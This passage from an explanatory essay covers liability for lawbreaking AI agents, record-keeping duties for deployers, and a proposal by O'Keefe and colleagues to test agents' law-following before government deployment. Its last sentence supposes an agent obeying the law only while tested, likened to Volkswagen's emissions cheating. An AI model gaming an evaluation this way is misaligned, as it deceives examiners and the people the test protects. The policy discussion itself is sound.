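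Victims also have to discover the breach and prove what caused it. The deployer usually holds the logs, so victims depend on its honesty, much as California depends on manufacturers to pass on its notices. A court could require the deployer to preserve and disclose the agent's records, and if any are missing, presume that the agent broke the rule. That would give deployers a reason to keep good records, but it would not help a victim who never learns that an agent was involved.

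O'Keefe and colleagues consider liability useful but too weak where an unlawful agent could do the most harm, especially in government. They propose requiring an agent to pass a test of whether it follows the law before a government may deploy it in a role where lawbreaking would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. For private companies, they are unsure how much advance regulation is justified, and suggest that developers could at least disclose which laws their agents follow and how reliably. A government test would need an independent examiner and scenarios the developer has not seen. Otherwise, an agent could pass by following the law only during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests by limiting their emissions only when tested.
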